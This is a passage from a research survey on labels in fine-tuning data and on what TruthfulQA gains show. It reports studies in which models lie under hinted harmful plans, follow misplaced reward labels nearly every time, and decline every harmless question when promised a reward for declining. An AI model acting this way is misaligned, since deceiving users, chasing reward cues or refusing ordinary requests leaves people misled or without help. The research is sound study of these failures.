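The unwanted trait leaks less when some training examples show only the wanted trait and carry no inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which nearly every example showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, such as technical vocabulary and harmful financial advice. They gave the 5 per cent of examples that showed only the wanted trait a variety of ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six set-ups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than when every example had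 the inoculation prompt, and on average the model kept more of the wanted trait. Mistakenly including examples of the unwanted trait among the clean ones increased the leakage considerably. These results fit the experiments with reliable and false text, where labels mostly worked best when the training data also showed how to answer without them.

### Recognising when a passage is not enough

For grounding, the more relevant purpose labels tell a model which knowledge to use. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) gave models a question and a passage, and instructed them to use only the passage and to answer "Not Provided" if it was insufficient.

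The test contains 3,320 answerable and 3,320 unanswerable questions. Each unanswerable question comes with a passage about a closely related topic. For example, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a passage about the 1905 theory of the effect. Commonly used models recognised only about 60 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

The method, US-Tuning, has two stages. In the first, the model trains on 646 question-passage pairs and learns to write only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". This teaches it to recognize when a passage lacks the information needed to answer, but also makes it too hesitant about questions it can answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on answerable questions would correct the hesitation, but the model would then answer questions it should decline.

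Li and colleagues' explanation fits the loss formula. If every training passage is sufficient, the instruction about insufficient passages never changes the right answer, so

`p(y | x, m) = p(y | x)`

and the model loses nothing by ignoring m. The second stage therefore adds instructions that do change the answer, for instance about its tense, length or format, to 300 answerable questions. GPT-4 writes the training answers and revises them until they satisfy every instruction. The aim is for the model to get used to following all of its instructions, including the one that happens to make no difference.

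After both stages, Llama 2 7B handled unanswerable questions up to 34.7 per cent better and scored up to 4.2 per cent higher overall than GPT-4, then a leading model. The test prompt included the instruction to decline both before and after training, so the gain comes from teaching the model to act on that statement of purpose, not from adding it.

### Learning the instruction itself

People usually write purpose labels in words and then train the model's weights. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, SynTra, that keeps the weights fixed and instead adjusts the system message, the general instruction that precedes a user's request. Training produces a series of numerical vectors that are added after the words of the message. Because these vectors aren't text, nobody can read what purpose they encode,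 if any.

In the artificial training task, the model gets a long list of random names and has to copy, for example, the first five whose first name starts with E. Any name not on the list is a hallucination, so software can detect hallucinations immediately. Before training, the two models in the study gave an exactly correct answer less than 1 per cent of the time.

To stop the model from learning quirks of the names task, Jones and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

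`L = α × L_names + (1 − α) × L_reference`

The reference term penalizes the model when its answers to 50,000 ordinary reading questions drift from the original model's answers, much like the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts. With α = 0.5, the two terms have equal weight.

Jones and colleagues then tested the models on answering search queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from doctor-patient conversations. They used GPT-4 to find statements in the outputs that the source did not support. The table gives the average percentage of outputs with at least one such statement.

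| What the training changed | Data | Orca 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 25.8 | 35.9 |
| All weights | Names only | 31.3 | 58.2 |
| All weights | Names and reference | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| System message | Names only | 23.6 | 48.3 |
| System message | Names and reference | 18.3 | 33.4 |

Fine-tuning all the weights on a task that rewards careful copying made Orca hallucinate more, with or without the reference data. Jones and colleagues expected a system message to carry over better because it works like a high-level instruction. Orca's results are consistent with this, although most of the improvement came from the clinical reports, where the hallucination rate fell from 47.0 to 28.6 per cent.

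With the reference data, by contrast, the two approaches were almost level on average for Vicuna, and changing all the weights gave better results on two of the three tasks. Without the reference data, both approaches made Vicuna much worse. For that model, preserving the old behaviour mattered more than putting the new behaviour in an instruction.

### Training for honesty in general

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses five test settings to compare many ways to stop models from stating things they have reason to treat as false. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the user asks neutrally, but incorrectly when the user hints at a harmful plan.

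The best single method, also one of the simplest, was to fine-tune the models on conversations in which the system message encourages deception but the assistant is honest anyway. In one example, an automotive adviser has instructions to play down safety problems and admits this when the user asks. None of the conversations came from the test settings, yet the average honesty rate rose from 27 to 52 per cent. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as code or web text, had a clearly smaller effect.

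A purpose label may not improve such data and, by the logic of inoculation, could do harm. If "Purpose: answer honestly" precedes every honest answer, the label accounts for the honesty just as "You always speak in Spanish" accounts for the Spanish, so the model would probably learn less about being honest without the label. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models that saw the inoculation prompt on every example kept less of the wanted trait.

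Wang and colleagues put a special marker before each question in the honesty data and tags around each honest answer, hoping to create a separate "honest-only" mode. Training in this mode also made the model's ordinary answers more honest, which partly eases the worry that honesty would stay confined to the mode. But the model in this mode was not clearly more honest than one trained on the plain data, and it still sometimes lied.

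The markers helped more at test time than in training. The best result, 65 per cent, came from training on the plain data and then adding the honest-only instruction and markers to the prompt. A developer with good honesty data might therefore do better to leave the purpose out of training and state it in the prompt.

The case for a purpose label is stronger when the right answer depends on the purpose. Suppose an old textbook says that water boils at 75 °C on Everest. A user who wants to know what the book says should be told 75 °C, and a user who wants the best current figure should be told about 70 °C. The label then supplies information missing from the question, as the country did in *MAPLE*. US-Tuning suggests that the training data would need examples where the two purposes lead to different answers, or the model could learn to ignore the label.

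### How much of this concerns facts

Very little of this evidence measures whether models state facts correctly. Tan and colleagues did test the knowledge of their insecure-code models, using MMLU and GPQA. The models scored about the same with and without inoculation, so the purpose label didn't add or remove knowledge. Wang and colleagues chose tests where the models gave signs of having the right information, so a higher honesty rate means a model states more of what it knows.

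US-Tuning and SynTra come closer, but they mainly measure grounding in supplied text. A model that repeats the old textbook's 75 °C is grounded in that text but wrong about Everest. Li and colleagues also report fewer hallucinations on general question answering, where the model relies on its own memory, but their method changes the training examples as well as the instructions, so we can't tell how much the stated purpose contributed.

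A more direct test could use Dubiński and colleagues' dataset of wrong trivia answers. One model would be trained on it with the instruction that asks for wrong answers, another without that instruction, and a third with an irrelevant instruction of the same length. All three would then answer new trivia questions without any instruction. Comparing how many false answers each gave would show whether stating the purpose during training had preserved the model's accuracy.

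## Tests that move or remove the label

If a label always points to the right answer, a model can fit the training data either by working out the answer or by following the label. Both methods bring the loss to nearly zero, so the loss doesn't favor working out the answer. High accuracy on test questions with the same labels doesn't show which method the model learned. To find out, an experimenter has to move or remove the label and see whether the model's answer changes.

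"Source: physics handbook" doesn't contain a temperature, so a model can't answer the Everest question from that label alone. The risk that a model will rely only on the label is greater when the label is attached to one of several possible answers or pieces of evidence.

### One question under three conditions

Jia and Wu tested labels on answers by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In every training question, "(Reward: 5)" followed the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" followed each of the others, like scores from a reward model. All the training answers were correct.

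They illustrate the test with the question "What is 2+2?". The last column of the table adds real data from 294 CommonsenseQA questions. It shows how far Qwen3's average score for the right option was above its score for one particular wrong option, the one that gets the high reward in the last row. (The scores are the raw values that a model converts into probabilities.)

| Label | (A) 3 | (B) 4 | (C) 5 | Answer from doing the sum | Answer from following the label | Lead of the right option |
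|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | – | – | B | None | 13.4 |
| On the right option | Reward: 0 | Reward: 5 | Reward: 0 | B | B | 23.7 |
| On a wrong option | Reward: 0 | Reward: 0 | Reward: 5 | B | C | −22.9 |

All the training examples look like the middle row, where both strategies give the same answer. Without a label, the right option had a clear lead, so the model could still answer from the question. Moving the label to a wrong option reversed that lead.

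The models' written answers changed just as much. When the label was on a wrong option, Qwen3 chose that option on 97 per cent of the questions, and Gemma and Llama chose it every time. Models fine-tuned on the same questions without labels chose it on 12 to 16 per cent. With the labels removed, the label-trained models still answered 72 to 78 per cent of the questions correctly, 2 to 8 points below the models trained without labels. A developer who tested only unlabelled questions would see a modest loss of accuracy and miss the models' dependence on the label.

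Other words had the same effect as "Reward" when used in training. Models trained with the nonsense label "(Florp: 5)" chose a wrong option that carried it on 99 to 100 per cent of questions, and the neutral word "Temperature" worked the same way. Wording did matter at test time, when Qwen3 trained with "Reward" followed a misplaced "Florp" on 81 per cent of questions, "Temperature" on 55 and "Cost" on 23. It also followed kinds of label it had not seen in training, such as "Quality: High" (80 per cent) and star ratings (91 per cent). Renaming a field after training would therefore be an unreliable fix.

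### How reliable the label is

A model that follows a very reliable label is predicting its training data well. Suppose each question has four options, and the label marks the right one with probability r and otherwise a random wrong one. It then marks any particular wrong option with probability (1 − r)/3. Seeing the label on an option should therefore multiply the odds of that option, compared with any other, by

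`3r / (1 − r)`

This factor is 3 when r is 0.5 and 27 when r is 0.9, and it grows without bound as r approaches 1. Suppose the question alone makes the right answer 20 times as probable as the wrong option that carries the label. The best prediction is then the right answer if r is 0.5, but the labeled wrong option if r is 0.9. Following the label in this way becomes a problem when labels are less reliable in use than they were in training.

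Jia and Wu found roughly this pattern when they varied r. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3 followed a misplaced label 5 per cent of the time after training with labels that were right half the time, and 95 per cent of the time after training with perfect ones. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems they converted to multiple choice, the rate rose steeply and reached the midpoint of its rise when labels were right about 86 to 94 per cent of the time. Labels that are right 95 per cent of the time, which many developers would consider good, are therefore accurate enough to make a model depend on them strongly.

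On GSM8K, the models also did much worse without labels. Models trained with labels that were right half the time answered 81 to 87 per cent of unlabelled problems correctly, while those trained with perfect labels answered only 32 to 41 per cent correctly. This may be because the training signal almost vanishes once the label makes the right answer nearly certain, as the formula dL/ds = −(1 − p) shows, so training does little to teach the model to solve the problem. But that doesn't explain why accuracy held up on CommonsenseQA. The two experiments used different label formats and training settings, and Jia and Wu don't explain the difference in results. The low-scoring models may also have never learned the skill, rather than lost it. Before fine-tuning, the models scored only 9 to 16 per cent in this short-answer format, partly because many outputs contained no readable answer.

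### Attempts to remove the dependence

Telling the models to ignore the label barely helped. With that instruction in the prompt, Qwen3 still chose the marked wrong option on 97 per cent of 300 questions, and Gemma chose it on all of them. The instruction corrected five of Qwen3's answers. Jia and Wu tried only one wording, so another might work better. Including an instruction to ignore the label in every training example didn't help either. The label was still always right in those examples, so training never penalised the model for following it.

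A second label could override the reward label. When "(Correct answer)" marked the right option and the reward label marked a wrong one, Qwen3 followed the reward label on only 14 per cent of questions. This shows that "(Correct answer)" had more influence than the reward label, but not that the model chose the right option because it was true.

Preference training also produced the dependence. Jia and Wu used DPO on Qwen3 with the same labelled questions, treating the right letter as the preferred answer and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. The resulting models began writing out reasoning and didn't reach an answer within the length limit, so the researchers checked which option letter had the highest score as the next token. When the label was on a wrong option, that option's letter scored highest on 81 per cent of questions with a weak penalty for departing from the original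 model, and on 62 per cent with a penalty twice as strong. The figure for supervised fine-tuning was 99 per cent, but the results aren't directly comparable because DPO used a lower learning rate and next-token scores may not match finished answers. With the strongest penalty, option A scored highest on every question, so that run can't show whether the label had an effect.

Labelled training may also strengthen an existing tendency instead of creating a new one. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned on general instructions, with no labelled questions, followed the misplaced reward label on 60 per cent of questions. Ordinary CommonsenseQA training may suppress this tendency, and labelled training may allow it to return. Measuring the tendency in the original models' written answers would help to test this explanation, but Jia and Wu did not do so.

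Most of the evidence comes from small models choosing among a few options, with at most 8,000 training examples and invented labels. Several of the follow-up experiments used only one training run. Jia and Wu did not measure how often real training data contain labels like these.

In one experiment that didn't use multiple choice, the training prompts promised a reward for completing ordinary requests properly, and the test prompts promised a reward for politely declining. Qwen3 and Gemma then declined all 200 harmless questions, such as what colour the sky is, while models trained without the promise declined none. The label worked as a statement of purpose, which the models followed even when it made no sense.

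### Swapping the ratings of sources

Labels on evidence are closer to the fact labels in the Everest example. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a rating of its source's reliability. Each model judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. It also gave its confidence and indicated whether to search for more evidence. The researchers then swapped the "high" and "low" ratings without changing the texts or source names.

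They argue that ratings should affect confidence and the decision to search, but not the verdict. In almost every comparison, confidence and searching changed in the expected direction. Verdicts also changed. In the main test, untrained Qwen3-8B changed 10.5 per cent of its verdicts, counting only cases where its confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. Reinforcement learning on fact-checking raised this to 15.0 per cent, although the ratings were not part of the reward.

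A smaller trained model classified two figures from the US immigration agency's website as supporting a claim about deported gang members. When the website's rating dropped from high to low, it classified the same figures as insufficient. A careful reader might do the same. Another case is harder to defend. The model first accepted a claim that people had not practised social distancing at a politician's funeral, then rejected it when a Facebook post's rating rose from low to high.

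The increase at 8 billion weights came entirely from changes to or from "insufficient", which rose from 6.3 to 12.5 per cent. Outright reversals fell from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent. Training also made the model choose "insufficient" on 26 per cent of claims instead of 16, which could explain some of the increase. The fall in reversals is evidence against the model having just learned that a low rating means "false", since that should have produced more reversals. The model could have learned this shortcut because every training claim with a low-rated source had "false" as its answer.

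Whether the training made the model less truthful depends partly on how accurate the ratings are. Declining to rely on a low-rated source may be sensible if the ratings are accurate, but the model will discard good evidence if they are outdated or somebody has tampered with them.

### Too little use of source information

Models can also rely on a source they have good reason to ignore. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitated the style of a website and came with a web address. They prompted the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives error rates for the anonymous message board 4chan, alone or alongside *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

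| Model | Used 4chan when it was the only relevant source | Failed to give Britannica's answer when the two disagreed | Included 4chan's information in a factual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

The low rates in the middle column show that the models could use information about sources, and when asked directly, they could say which sources were better. But most still answered when the unreliable source was the only one with an answer. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that a piece of fan fiction was creative writing but still included a grant programme that appeared only in that piece. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the exact rates may be out of date.

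Repetition can also outweigh the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from invented sources. Most models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals. But all 13 shifted towards a social media user's version when it appeared twice, even though the second copy added no evidence. Two copies of one forum post could similarly outweigh a handbook's figure for Everest.

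The formula for reliable labels also gives a standard for how much a hint should change a model's answer probabilities. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told small reasoning models that a predictor had accuracy r on four-option questions, then gave its prediction. If a model treats r as correct, the prediction should shift the log-odds of the predicted option by log(3r/(1 − r)). The table compares this value with the average shifts they measured.

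| Stated accuracy | Ideal shift | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rule the option out | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

A shift of +2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, enough to raise an option's probability from 25 to 71 per cent. The models therefore moved strongly towards an answer even when its source was described as never right. Qwen's shift was about right for a source with 95 per cent accuracy, but far too large for sources with low accuracy. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still produced an average shift of +0.44 in both models. The models did move away from an option when a professor said it was *not* the answer, so they could use negative information when it was stated plainly.

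Jia and Wu's models adjusted to the label's reliability across thousands of training examples, whereas Guo and colleagues' models adjusted far too little when a sentence in the prompt stated the reliability. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that a note in the prompt about a label's accuracy is a poor substitute for training data in which the label has that accuracy.

### Which designs reduce dependence

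Jia and Wu tested an obvious remedy, mixing in unlabelled examples, by labelling only a small share of the training questions. This table shows accuracy when the label is on a wrong option.

| Share of questions labelled | Gemma | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 66.8% |
| 1% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| 2% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The 1 per cent share amounted to only 61 labelled questions, and accuracy without labels stayed above 80 per cent throughout. It makes sense that the remedy is weak, because training on an unlabelled example teaches the model p(y | x) and doesn't penalise it for following a label when there is one. The same applies to MeCo's cooldown, which prepares a model for prompts without labels but not for prompts with wrong labels.

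Label dropout, which removes the label from randomly chosen examples, has the same limitation. When only 10 per cent of the questions were labelled, in effect a dropout rate of 90 per cent, the models still followed the label. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that 10 per cent label dropout helped a chess model that follows written descriptions of a playing style to perform better without text, with almost no downside. That experiment did not involve facts or misleading labels.

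Training with imperfect labels directly penalises a model for following them blindly. On ARC-Challenge, labels that were right half the time nearly eliminated the model's dependence on them, and accuracy on unlabelled questions was 91 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for perfect labels. But ordinary labelling errors are probably too rare to have this effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models still absorbed false definitions when the tag on them was right 95 per cent of the time. A developer might have to add errors on purpose, which would also make the label less informative.

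Su and colleagues tried a more targeted version, training on each claim with both the original and the swapped ratings but the same correct verdict. In the main test, the share of changed verdicts fell from 8.9 to 7.8 per cent in a model with 4 billion weights. The ratings still affected the model's confidence, and the improvement also appeared in tests that removed the ratings. However, reversals were as common as before, and the method had no detectable effect in a model with 8 billion weights. Training was short, with 311 claims and 25 steps.

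Consistency training goes further by teaching a model to behave the same with and without a hint. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, report that it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues. But it can also teach a model to ignore good hints. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on two small models and found that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training hints came before the question, and the protection was usually much weaker when the hint came after the answer options. Placing training hints in several positions helped with this, but it didn't help the models keep using correct hints.

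Gupta and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning experiment with more promising results. Hints were right half the time and the reward depended on the correct answer. The models kept their performance when the hint was right. Schuster and colleagues also reduced a bias towards repeated information without removing useful source preferences. They trained a small model to give the same answers whether or not one source's information was repeated, and added a prompt about credibility. When government sources were compared with unattributed information, the effect of repetition fell by 79 per cent, while the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government source.

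None of these experiments tested output labels, which the model writes itself. A label written after the answer can't serve as a shortcut to it. Fan and colleagues put labels in this position, at the end of pre-training documents, and some of these let a model match ordinary training with a fifth less text, but the researchers did not test whether the model depended on them. A label written before the answer could still mislead the model. To test this, an experimenter could replace "Status: disputed" with "Status: established fact" in a half-finished response and let the model continue. If the model then stated the same claim more confidently, or switched to another claim, its answer would depend on the label.

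## What one benchmark gain can and cannot show

A label can change a model's answers without making them more truthful, so developers also need to measure truthfulness. They usually use a benchmark, often TruthfulQA. How much a higher score means depends on the benchmark's questions and scoring method.

### What TruthfulQA measures

The original benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They target what *TruthfulQA* calls imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model is likely to make because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing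 them on the model.

The Everest question would fit well in TruthfulQA, because many people would answer 100 °C. Models also often make up birth dates for obscure people, but a question about one of those dates would not fit. A label could therefore raise a model's TruthfulQA score by making it less likely to repeat popular beliefs, without helping it recall any facts.

The best model in 2021 gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, probably because they had learned people's misconceptions better. That pattern has since reversed. *New, improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models in general. It attributes the score to background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which comes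 largely from post-training. If every developer instilled that orientation equally well, most of the remaining differences would reflect knowledge. A comparison between two different base models is therefore weak evidence about a training method.

Scores also come in several formats. In the main version, the model writes an answer, and a person or a classifier trained on people's verdicts judges whether it is true. In the multiple-choice version, software computes the probability the model assigns to each of several reference answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer is more probable than every false one. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers, and MC3 is the share of true answers that are more probable than every false one. Many people now show the model all the options and ask it to pick one instead.

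### Answering without seeing the question

Showing the options together makes guessing easier. Suppose the options for a hidden question are "100 °C", "the same temperature as at sea level", "the usual boiling point of water" and "about 70 °C". The first three amount to the same answer, so if only one option is right, it must be the last. According to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed that even a small classifier could come close to the best scores on the original multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. It did so by eliminating paraphrases and picking the odd one out.

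TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. Nearly all the models they compared scored higher on this version than on the old one, which the creators took as a sign that the extra options had not been giving answers away and that past results were probably valid. This is weak evidence, because random guessing scores 50 per cent with two options and at most 20 per cent with five or six. A better reason to trust the older MC1 results is that the original procedure scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

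The new version has a different weakness, which is that an answer's wording can help reveal whether it is true. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of that wording: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, and the length and variety of its words. Without the question, the classifier labelled 68.9 per cent of answers correctly as true or false. Negation was the strongest clue. According to the *Judging by the Cover* project page, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on half of the answer pairs, again without the questions. It chose the true answer in 83 per cent of the remaining pairs.

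Some of this is unavoidable, since "No" is often the right reply to a question about a myth. But a model could then score higher just by learning to prefer negative, qualified answers. Training on labels such as "weakly supported" might well teach that preference, whether or not the model learned anything about evidence.

Chandak and colleagues caution that a model that can see the question doesn't necessarily use such clues. Anything trained on TruthfulQA itself is more likely to use them. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on its answers, each using the internal values of a different language model, and tested them on 131 new pairs about similar misconceptions. In these pairs, the false answer had the negation, the hedging and the extra length, so the test was like the moved-label test, with writing style in place of the label. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance,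 and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B was right 26.7 per cent of the time. On 131 ordinary factual pairs, written without regard to these features, the same nine scored between 53 and 68 per cent.

Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned set of 476 pairs, on which their six features predict the truth only 52.2 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on this set did better on the reversed pairs (45.0 per cent for the one built on Llama 3.2 3B). The cleaned set may still contain other clues. When Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model to look for clues in GoldenSwag, a corrected version of a common-sense benchmark, it reached 93 per cent accuracy without seeing the questions, compared with 87 per cent on the original benchmark.

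### Twenty points for Mistral

One of the largest published gains on TruthfulQA comes from a method that trains a model to be wrong. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, fine-tuned a copy of a model on 10,000 false answers from HaluEval, a collection of true and hallucinated answers. When the original model writes, their method scores each possible next token x by

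`F(x) = β log p_original(x) − log p_false(x)`

where β sets the strength of the contrast. A token loses points if the copy trained on falsehoods finds it likely. The method considers only tokens that the original model finds reasonably plausible, because it would otherwise penalise correct grammar too.

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.1 | 58.5 |
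| TruthfulQA (MC1) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 37.6 | 46.3 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | Llama 2 7B Chat | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| ARC | Llama 2 7B Chat | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.4 | 46.0 |

The gain of almost 20 points brought Mistral level with GPT-4's score of 59 on this measure, but TruthfulQA is the only test Zhang and colleagues report for Mistral. Llama 2 gained 8.7 points on TruthfulQA and 2.5 on biographies, while its score on exam questions barely changed. Multiplying the averages for response rate, length and accuracy gives about 5.7 false claims per biography requested, down from 6.2. This is a real improvement, but its size would be hard to guess from the TruthfulQA result.

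Zhang and colleagues ran the biography test on a separate copy of the model, which they trained on 3,500 false biographies, so even that result doesn't show that one modified model became more truthful in two areas. They did check HaluEval for text that overlaps with TruthfulQA and found none.

Part of the gain could also come from the style of the false answers. Namjoo and colleagues report that hallucinated answers in HaluEval average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, so their classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. A model trained only on the hallucinated answers learns their style along with their errors, and the subtraction penalises both. Penalising style could raise scores on TruthfulQA, whose false answers also have a recognisable style. Running the same method on pairs with the stylistic clues reversed would help to settle this.

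Newer work still relies on these scores. *DHI* (2026) describes a contrastive method that also trains on HaluEval and tests on MC1 to MC3. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses the three scores to check whether a method works beyond its own data.

### A score of 99.32 per cent

Liu and Sajda (2024) report a more striking result in *Roe*. Their method compares the loss on each training example's correct answer with a running average. The model trains on the correct answer unless the loss is well above the average, in which case it trains on "I don't know". This resembles labelling facts as known or unknown, with the label based on the loss. After this training on about 800,000 examples, the original Llama 7B scored 99.32 per cent on TruthfulQA.

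The test used an unusual format, in which each of the 737 questions had one correct answer, two incorrect ones, "I don't know" and "none of the above". Llama 7B scored 83.51 per cent in this format without any fine-tuning, while GPT-3.5, a far more capable model, scored 39.95. On the standard MC1 measure, the same untuned Llama scores about 24. A format that ranks a weaker model so far above a stronger one must be measuring something besides truthfulness. One possible influence is the position of the correct option, which could be tested by shuffling the options.

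A score that high is also odd. TruthfulQA reports that an outside researcher who checked 100 questions disagreed with 7 per cent of the reference answers. It suggests that some of these disagreements may have been the researcher's own mistakes, but a model that scores 99 per cent still matches the answer key more often than a careful person did.

The model also did not do what the training was meant to teach. It chose "I don't know" on none of the 737 questions. Picking the true option from a list is evidently easier than writing a true answer. Another model, trained by the same method on 52,000 examples, scored 79.38 per cent, but in one of the written answers that Liu and Sajda print, it was asked which common vaccines permanently modify your DNA and named the HPV vaccine, though none of them do.

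### The closest thing to a combined test

An obvious experiment would be to put labels for facts, reasoning steps and purpose into one fine-tuning set and test the resulting model on TruthfulQA. Searches turn up no such study, though one may exist.

Hu, He and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 HaluEval questions, each with a supporting fact from Wikipedia. They trained the model to answer the question directly, to write the supporting fact given only the question, and to answer given both. In some versions, they put a tag before each name in the fact to show its type, such as person or place. The loss also gave slightly more weight to names and other important words. So the data had facts and a kind of label, but it didn't label reasoning steps or purpose.

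On its own, the full method lowered MC1 from 24.60 to 24.48, or one question out of 817. MC2 rose from 37.76 to 38.62. Scores on two text-completion tests rose more, by 2.7 and 2.4 points. Hu and colleagues got their high TruthfulQA scores by adding the method to TruthX, an existing technique that edits a model's internal values. TruthX alone scored 50.67 on MC1, and the combination scored 51.41.

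Hu and colleagues included TruthX in all their ablations, which show what the type tags added. They saved the model at many points during training and reported the version with the best MC1 score and the version with the best MC2 score.

| Saved model | Measure | Without type tags | With type tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MC1 | MC1 | 52.26 | 51.29 |
| Best MC1 | MC2 | 73.30 | 72.46 |
| Best MC2 | MC1 | 50.18 | 49.33 |
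| Best MC2 | MC2 | 73.42 | 74.32 |

The tags helped on one of the four comparisons and hurt on three. The drop in the first row is eight questions. Hu and colleagues chose the saved model by its test score, which inflates every figure in the table. They also used the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, for every run, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary with other seeds.

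Companies have also tried tags in fine-tuning data. In *Dynamic Semantic Tags Reduce Hallucinations in Small-LLM Post-Training*, Vidyarthi, Pimpalgaonkar and colleagues describe using them to train a small model to explain why a credit card suits a particular customer. This narrow task requires the model to stick to the facts it is given, and success at it would not imply that the model repeats fewer popular misconceptions.

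### From 40 to 45 per cent

Suppose that adding labels raises a model's score on all 817 TruthfulQA questions from 40 to 45 per cent, or from 327 right answers to 368. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

`√(0.40 × 0.60/817 + 0.45 × 0.55/817) ≈ 0.024`

or about 2.4 points. The gain is 2.05 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 4 per cent of comparisons. Most researchers would call it significant, but only just.

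Both models answered the same questions, though, so it makes more sense to look at the ones where they differ. Suppose 90 answers changed from wrong to right and 49 from right to wrong. The other 678 say nothing about which model is better. If the labels made no difference, the 139 changes should split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

`z = (90 − 49) / √(90 + 49) ≈ 3.5`

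A result that extreme would occur by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons. The same 5-point gain would be much less convincing if 250 answers had improved and 209 had worsened. The net gain would still be 41 questions, but z would fall to 1.9. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two percentages.

Both calculations treat the two models as fixed and estimate only how the result might vary with other questions of the same kind. They don't cover variation between training runs. A developer wants to know whether the method works, and fine-tuning the same model again with a different seed would change some of its answers. If scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and two runs of an identical recipe would differ by 5 points or more about 8 per cent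 of the time. With five runs of each recipe, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be about 1.3 points, so variation between runs would be unlikely to explain a 5-point gain.

Results also look better when researchers have many chances to find one. If a method has no effect and they try it on ten independent tests, the probability of at least one result with p < 0.05 is

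`1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40`

Overlap between real benchmarks changes the exact figure, and choosing among label formats, learning rates and saved models can raise it. Requiring p < 0.005 on each of the ten tests brings the probability of at least one false positive back to about 5 per cent. Of the two results above, only the paired one would pass that threshold.

Even a tiny p-value is evidence only that the score probably changed for some reason other than chance. The p-value would be the same if the gain came only from the model learning to start more answers with "No".

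### Outside the training subject

A real gain can also be limited to the subject of the training data. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models to write more accurate biographies. They had each model write several biographies of the same person, checked the facts, and trained it to prefer the more accurate biography in each pair. They repeated this with five training methods, including DPO and KTO, and tested the models on biographies of other people and on three different tasks. The "after" columns give the lowest and highest scores among the five methods.

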